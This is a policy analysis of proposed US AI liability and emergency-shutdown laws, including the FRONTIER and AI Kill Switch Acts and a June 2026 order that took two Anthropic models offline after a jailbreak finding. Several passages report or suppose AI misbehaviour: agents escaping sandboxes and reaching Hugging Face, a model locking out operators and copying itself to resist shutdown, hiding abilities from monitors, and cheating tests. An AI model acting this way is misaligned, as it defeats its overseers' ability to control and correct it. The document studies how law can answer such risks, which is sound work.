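Under the ARCH Act, the families have the simplest case. If the developer's money is divided in proportion to the claims, each family receives $7.5 million. But the act does not specify whether businesses can recover lost income. If they can, the claims reach $10 billion and each family's share falls to $3 million. A legislature could prevent this by giving claims for death and injury priority over claims for financial loss.

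The families would recover more money under the Product Liability Act, but they would have to show that the model was defective. That is fairly easy when an agent has falsely reported a test. Holding the cloud company liable would be harder. A reseller is liable only "to the extent" that its acts were a proximate cause, and a court could read those words as limiting its liability to its own share.

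If the families alone sued under the AI LEAD Act, the developer could pay them in full. But the businesses would probably sue under state law at the same time and could use up the developer's assets. If that left the developer bankrupt and outside the families' case, the families could seek payment from the software company and the engineering firm, which have $420 million between them.

Under the RISE Act, the developer would owe nothing if it made the required disclosures and was not reckless. The software company could claim the same protection, because the bill counts anyone who sells an AI product under their own name as a developer. If all of the engineering firm's insurance went to the families, each family would receive about $167,000. The RISE Act therefore leaves the loss with the people least able to prevent or pay for it, which is hard to justify for accidents on this scale. Limiting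 the protection to claims by the professional's own clients would preserve most of its purpose.

### Immunity for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would also protect from liability the licensed verification organisations that the largest developers would have to hire. The U.S. House of Representatives' text makes a verifier immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for loss caused by or related to a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The verifier must have held its licence when it assessed the model, but losing the licence later would not expose it to suits over earlier work.

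The immunity would cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a dangerous weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The blackout would probably fall outside the definition because an engineer approved the settings. A verifier that had carelessly assessed that model could therefore be sued, but it would be immune if the same model had attacked the grid by itself.

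The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries that the verifier causes by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. A claimant must show that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. This is harder to prove than recklessness. A verifier that skipped half its tests because it was short of staff would almost certainly be immune. A verifier that took a bribe to approve a model it knew to be dangerous might be liable for deaths and serious physical injuries, but not for property losses, even if a company lost $1 billion.

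Claimants suing a verifier would need clear and convincing evidence, which means persuading the court that their account is highly probable, rather than just more likely than not, as in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's internal documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. The assessment reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the published versions could leave out sensitive material. Claimants would therefore have to describe the verifier's intentions before seeing its files, and would probably need a whistleblower. If the verifier had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance, the claim would fail automatically.

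The case for immunity is that few good verifiers would take the work without it. A large accounting firm might earn $3 million a year from assessing one developer. If the work carried a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a $5 billion judgment, the expected loss would be $5 million a year and the firm would decline. A tiny verifier with almost no assets would accept, because it has little to lose. Unlimited liability could leave the job to the organisations least able to do it. The bill's sponsors evidently expect some difficulty, because the bill would require government auditors to report every year on whether the market has enough verifiers.

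The worry is that verifiers, like other paid auditors, have a reason to please their clients. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage this, but the bill removes most of that threat. The remaining threat is loss of the licence, which the government would have to revoke if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it works only if officials are willing to punish a verifier, and it doesn't compensate victims.

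A cap on liability would be a better compromise than near-total immunity. If the cap were ten times annual fees, a verifier with fees of $20 million a year could owe up to $200 million for reckless work. An insurer could plausibly cover that, and would have its own reason to check the quality of the assessments.

### New bills after the election

Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democrat, has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026) reported the proposal on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bill could help bystanders harmed in a catastrophe. It is also consistent with protecting verifiers, if the aim is to make the developer pay for harm and leave the verifier free to criticise the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, which appears to cover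 the same draft, reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day.

Some Republicans also support tougher rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. Criminal liability could deter executives whose company could not pay damages, because they can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. But prosecutors would normally have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

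By 10 November, Democrats were preparing bills on company liability, independent testing and consumer protection, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. The AI LEAD and RISE Acts will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

The Future of Life Institute's bills could advance in the states without Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If a state adopted the ARCH Act, the act would apply to a catastrophe anywhere, as long as people in that state could use the model.

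## Emergency powers: definition, existing law and arguments

In the blackout example, a lawsuit could compensate the families but could not have prevented the blackout. To prevent an imminent harm, an official needs legal authority to order the developer to stop. A law creating this emergency power must specify five things: the trigger (how much danger justifies an order), the decision-maker, the permitted action, the duration, and the review (who can overturn the order, and how soon).

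American law on surface mining has included a power of this kind since 1977. If a federal inspector finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, the inspector must order the mine's operator to stop the dangerous work. The order lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a hearing. The operator can ask the Interior Department for temporary relief, and the department must grant or refuse it within five days. The operator can then go to court. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1981.

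A mine inspector can see that a slope is about to collapse, but officials worried about an AI model may have only a disputed test result. They could rarely prove in time that mass deaths were imminent, if the law required that, but they could nearly always show a "national security concern". The other elements of an emergency power can partly make up for a loose trigger. Weak evidence may justify an order that expires after three days unless a judge extends it, but not one that lasts a year.

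### Shutdown duties, release gates and bans

A duty to keep a shutdown capability applies at all times, but by itself it leaves the developer to decide when to use that capability. The capability is therefore of little use in an emergency if the developer refuses to use it. California's SB 1047 had such a duty but no special power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act has both the duty and the power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

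A pre-release gate applies to every covered model, whether or not anyone suspects danger. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department needed for the tests, which could include code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a developer with sales of $20 billion a year, or $55 million a day, that minimum is less than 2 per cent of revenue.

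The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly on every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one. That is plausible, because within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. But Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with the same titles as the Hawley bill's sections on testing and penalties.

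A permanent ban does not require an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill for one on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to operate.

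During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, an amount of computing that would cost about $14 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and its rules were in place. Its sponsors call the pause temporary, but a president could prolong it for years by leaving posts unfilled.

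The definition of superintelligence is also a problem. In the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The criticism has some force, because a lawyer could credibly argue that current models match people at a broad range of tasks. The House text, as The Standard describes it, sets a higher bar by requiring a system to surpass humans in most fields.

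The ban would also let the new department order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Officials could use this power whether or not there was an emergency. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

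### How Commerce took two models offline

No federal statute expressly lets an official shut down an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to doing so with export law. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report of the finding reached the government.

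At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, and did not specify the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed online.

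The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 wrote code to demonstrate how a vulnerability could be exploited, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models so that others could check the claim. The government did not publish its evidence.

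On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

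Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. In a letter that Reuters saw, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. He also said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Only four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

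### Whether the order was legal

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another in the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision obviously justifies cutting off a Canadian lawyer or a nurse in Ohio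 on a work visa.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export at all. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export as long as no technology or source code changed hands. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities by distillation. But the regulations are more lenient with finished software, which carries a similar risk. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, while giving him the version that computers run does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

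Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which particular answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. This would support restricting those answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, and the two sides disagreed on that point.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane.

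| Element | Surface mining law | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent danger to public health or safety | A national-security concern that the letter did not specify |
| Decision-maker | Federal inspector | Secretary of commerce |
| Permitted action | Stop the dangerous work | Require a licence for access by any foreign national |
| Duration | 30 days unless the government holds a hearing | Until Commerce chose to lift it |
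| Review | Answer within five days, then a court | A lawsuit, though the export statute excludes most ordinary judicial review |

Even if the order was lawful, it did not require a domestic shutdown. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Commerce never told Anthropic to switch the models off for the general public. The company did so only because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. A developer with good identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. An export order also could not have stopped American engineers from testing a dangerous model on the company's own machines, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

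### Sanctions and defence production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury has used it to bar Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), but a senator's speech does not trigger these powers.

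The act is poorly suited to a domestic shutdown. If an American developer's model is dangerous to Americans because of a flaw in its training, the threat does not come from abroad. Government lawyers might point to the developer's foreign investors as a foreign interest, but they would still have to show a foreign threat. Congress has also barred the president from using the act to regulate "informational materials", a term that might cover a model or its answers. Executive Order 13873, an earlier emergency order on information technology, doesn't help much either, because it was meant to control imports from foreign adversaries.

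The Defense Production Act lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to fill defence contracts first. Biden based his reporting rules on the act, but it has no provision for stopping a company's work because the work is unsafe. Officials could try to use it indirectly, for example by reserving a cloud provider's chips for military work to force a dangerous training run to stop. But a court might well question whether defence was the real purpose, and the developer could move its work elsewhere. Presidents can't easily assume the power to stop unsafe work on their own. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

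### The argument for a new power

The case for a new statute rests on four premises:

1. An AI emergency may develop faster than courts or Congress can act.
2. The developer may not stop its own model.
3. The government's existing powers are too uncertain to rely on.
4. An emergency order would work.

Congress is slow and rarely passes a contested law in under a month. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but the government first needs a law that the developer is breaking. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, but it could do so only because Amazon's researchers had found the flaw. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to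 Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. An emergency power would have been useless during that time because nobody knew there was an emergency. The premise therefore holds for dangers that last at least a few days and that someone notices, which makes incident reporting almost as important as the power itself.

The evidence on whether developers will stop voluntarily is mixed. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all promised to halt or pause development if it became unsafe, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is now too harsh on Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Phillips. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research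 to improve later ones. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

These commitments show that some developers will accept a delay, at least when they choose it and can reverse it. But the premise doesn't depend on all developers being reckless. If each of five companies would stop in time in nine emergencies out of ten, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would stop when they needed to would be 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, and the government would need the power only for any company that didn't.

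The premise that existing powers are uncertain is the best supported of the four. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because it thought that Commerce lacked authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology, and authority over domestic access is weaker still. Anthropic obeyed at once in June despite the doubtful authority, but a company facing a longer suspension might go to court, and a judge could block the order in the middle of a real emergency. Doubtful authority also harms developers, because it leaves officials to improvise without standards to meet.

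Whether an order would work depends on the emergency. The June case is good evidence that a cooperative company can withdraw a hosted model within hours. It provides little evidence about a model that resists shutdown, which is the scenario that critics of mandatory kill switches concentrate on. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the problem of unpredictable agents won't be so simple to fix. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. Staff could still cut the power to those servers, but this wouldn't stop copies the model had made elsewhere. The switch would also attract hackers, who could use it to disable every service that relied on the model. Regular drills, and approval from at least two people for each shutdown, would reduce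 both risks without removing them.

For hosted models, this evidence supports Jason Green-Lowe's view that emergency powers would help with dangers that unfold over days.

### Political abuse

An official who can shut down a company's product can use that power to punish the company for other reasons, and the government was already in conflict with Anthropic before June. In February, after a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use of its models, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court. After the June order, defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

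That does not prove retaliation, since Amazon raised the alarm and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Anthropic was also not the only company affected. Late in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked having the government pick the customers. But OpenAI's case is no more reassuring, because there was no formal order to challenge. Together, these actions make misuse a realistic danger, even if no one has proved it in the June case.

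Amodei had proposed a partial answer a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found that it presented unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute could require a written finding, the agreement of a second official from another agency, and equal treatment of any model with the same dangerous ability. Congress should also bar the use of export letters to shut down models in the United States. Otherwise an administration that couldn't meet the new law's standards could use an export letter instead.

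### Mistaken orders and dependent services

Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past safeguards for one specific task, developers would have to stop releasing models. No company knows how to prevent all such tricks. But a shutdown order can be justified even when officials aren't certain the danger is real. Suppose a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, and officials see a 1 per cent chance that the model will otherwise help someone do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. An 18-day order would cost $900 million, so it would be only just worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. A three-day order would cost $150 million and might give testers time to find out whether the danger was real.

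If the attacker could get the same code from another model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent almost none of the damage, however grave it was. A sound trigger would therefore depend on what the suspect model adds to tools that are already available. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale that includes this factor, along with how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover the method. The scale would be a useful starting point, but officials shouldn't let developers alone decide how dangerous their own failures are.

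A mistaken order also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. The model had been public for only three days, so a judge might have questioned how much the company could have come to depend on it. A business that had relied on a model for two years would have a stronger complaint.

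An order could reduce the damage by requiring a fallback. Anthropic now sends requests that Fable 5 blocks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and a suspended model's customers could be switched in the same way. Officials could also slow a model down or disable one function before suspending it entirely. Suspension poses a particular risk to cybersecurity teams, because losing a model that finds software flaws can leave their systems more exposed. Under the June order, organisations that defend critical infrastructure waited two weeks for an exemption, as did Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been the people best able to fix the problem. An emergency law could exempt repair staff and vital services from the start. It could also compensate others who suffer losses through no fault of their own, as the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft proposed.

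### Open weights and foreign rivals

The government cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. On 1 December 2026 the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon also hosts on its Bedrock service. If officials had found a dangerous flaw the next day, they could have asked Amazon to stop hosting Ergo, but Amazon could not have deleted the copies on private servers. Officials could also have sent orders to other large cloud companies, which would have made the model harder to run at scale.

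An order can fully contain an open-weight model only before the model is released. The two measures above that would apply at that stage have large gaps. The Risk Evaluation Act counts publishing the weights as deployment, but its tests can't prevent publication. The Sanders and Casar pause would cover Ergo only if training took at least 10^25 operations. With 55 billion active parameters, Ergo would reach that figure at about 30 trillion training tokens. A power to delay publication for a short time would fill the gap if officials had access to the model in time to test it.

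Foreign developers are also mostly beyond the reach of American orders. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's code. If an American order removes an ability that a Chinese model still offers, it takes a product from American customers and does little to hinder attackers. Rozenshtein adds that a long suspension could shake confidence in the American industry. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements, which could take years. In the meantime, the best protection is to keep orders short and use them only where the American model is clearly more dangerous than its foreign rivals. That comparison would matter much less for a model that had begun to copy itself or attack other systems, because the model itself would be the threat.

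### Speech and due process

Opponents of emergency powers can argue that a model's answers are speech, so an order to withdraw the model is a prior restraint. The law on this is unsettled. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the full court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. A year later another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left room for the government to regulate what the code does. Legion made a related argument in its lawsuit, claiming that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

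An order is easier to defend if it targets what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the opinions it expresses. An order against publishing weights is harder to defend than one against a hosted service, because it stops people from sharing information. This is a problem for supporters of emergency powers, since nobody can reverse publication.

The Constitution also requires due process, usually notice and a hearing, before the government deprives a company of its property. The mining case shows that in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards if it comes quickly. A developer also needs to know the case against it. Anthropic says that Commerce at first gave it only verbal evidence of the flaw. If the evidence is secret, officials could show it to a judge and give the developer a summary. If the mining law's five-day limit had applied in June, and Anthropic had asked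 for relief on the night of the letter, Commerce would have had to answer by 17 June, almost two weeks before it lifted the controls.

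## Two bills to stop a dangerous model

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would each create an express power to stop an AI model. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that neither bill fits well. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the commerce secretary act on evidence that a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the secretary of homeland security act after a model has misbehaved, even if it has done little harm.

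### What the commerce secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind covered by the verifiers' immunity: help with a weapon, escape from control, or unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes. Damage to intangible property such as data counts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

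The bill sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and doesn't define "material". If officials saw a 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion loss, lawyers could argue equally well for or against an order.

The bill is also unclear about whether it covers dangerous help that other models already give. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued in June that Fable 5 added nothing to what Claude Haiku 4.5 offered the public. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters did not want to excuse a model because another model gives the same help. Congress should choose one rule, preferably one based on how much the model adds to everything already available.

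The secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and reasons behind it. The secretary would also have to consult the new under secretary for AI security, but could overrule that official. An order could apply only to particular users or uses, or only while a named safeguard was missing. In June, for example, an order could have barred Fable 5 from searching for software flaws until Anthropic had installed its new filter, without restricting the model's other uses.

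### Forty-five days, then ninety

The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

The table assumes that the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and that the secretary then takes all the time allowed.

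| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy, if the order was issued on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary's decision |
| 44 | Last safe day to issue a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

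A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, by day 38 at the latest. If the secretary missed the decision deadline, a final order could still follow a late decision, but only while the provisional order was in effect, until day 45 at the latest. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. These limits would give the department a strong reason to work quickly.

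At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that it is supported by "adequate evidence", a term the bill does not define. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge it. Thirty days is a long time compared with the five that the surface mining law allows for a decision on temporary relief.

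Applying for rescission may end an order sooner than waiting for a hearing decision. A developer could apply against a provisional or final order, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The secretary would have to lift all or part of an order once the imminent risk had gone or the developer had met the order's conditions. A company that repaired its model and applied within the first week could therefore have an answer by day 21, before any hearing decision was due.

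A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Commerce would have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so customers might get no official explanation of why a service had disappeared.

### The wait for a judge

No court could hear an ordinary challenge, such as a claim that the secretary had misjudged the evidence, until there was a final order. The federal trial court in Washington would have ten days from the filing to set a timetable, but would face no deadline for a ruling. In the example above, a developer that sued on day 44 might not have a timetable until day 54. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise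 unlawful.

If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer would apparently never get ordinary review. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so they would have fallen within the provisional period. A secretary could suspend a disfavoured company's new model for six weeks on weak evidence, then let the order lapse.

The bill lets courts hear certain constitutional claims at any time. A developer could argue on day 1 that section 8 permits an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. It is less clear whether the developer could challenge a particular order as unconstitutional that early, because the exception covers only claims against the section itself or the secretary's structure or authority under the act. A safer design would let a judge decide after about a week whether there was enough evidence to keep a provisional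 order in force.

### Copies, partners and penalties

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted with them. A cloud provider that knowingly kept running the suspended model for its developer would therefore also break the law.

Under the bill, an order suspending a model also covers modified versions, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones, unless the order provides otherwise. This stops a developer from making small changes to the model and releasing it under another name. Orders also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings. If a company had finished distilling the model into a smaller one before the order, the order would not cover the smaller model unless the secretary named it separately. Someone outside the company who had trained a model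 on the suspended model's outputs would not be bound unless they were acting in concert with the developer.

The civil penalty is up to $10 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer with sales of $55 million a day could afford to pay that for some time. The criminal penalties are harder to treat as a business cost, because a person who wilfully violated an order could spend up to ten years in prison.

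### The clause that binds the president

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court immediately. This clause is a sensible response to the June dispute because it would stop a president from using export law or defence powers to avoid the new hearings and deadlines.

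But the clause depends on the official's reason for acting. The June letter mentioned an unspecified national-security concern, not an imminent catastrophe. If a future secretary wrote the same letter, the developer would have to persuade a judge that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause could avoid this problem by covering any order that makes a developer withdraw a model from American users for safety reasons.

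The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. Under section 8, another law could authorise such an order only if it "expressly refers" to the section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the homeland security secretary could order the shutdown of a model that had merely disobeyed its operators, but perhaps not of one that was about to kill thousands of people. Adding a cross-reference to the AI Kill Switch Act would fix this, but Congress would still have to decide which department was in charge.

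### Homeland Security's kill switch

Under the text of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives, the homeland security secretary would have 90 days to issue a rule for covered companies. The rule would require them to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems from processing requests, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the systems down. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical computer systems. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that no current law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down their systems.

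The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures for use when there is credible evidence of a coming incident. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one ability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These options could matter more than the switch to a hospital whose records system runs on the model. But the bill requires the secretary only to consider them, along with the danger that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

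The order power applies only after a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

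The damage threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. The last kind could cover a coding assistant that cheats to make a test pass. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

These definitions are better suited to a model that disobeys instructions than to one that helps a malicious user. If a terrorist were following a model's instructions for making a pathogen, the homeland security secretary might be unable to act until at least ten people had died, whereas the commerce secretary could act as soon as the danger was imminent.

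A company that received an order would have to preserve the system's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington. It would not have to wait for a second order before petitioning, which is a clear advantage over the FRONTIER Act.

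The bill does not make orders expire or require the secretary to lift them when the danger has passed, so a company that lost in court could remain shut down indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day limits would correct this serious omission.

The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary duties and $20 million a day for defying an order, but no criminal penalties. It also forgives a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in a real emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time. The grace period is reasonable for a late form, but Congress should not apply it to a failed shutdown.

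### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents, copies of a model that can use tools and act by themselves, worked in sandboxes. These isolated virtual computers could download software from a shared internal store but were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

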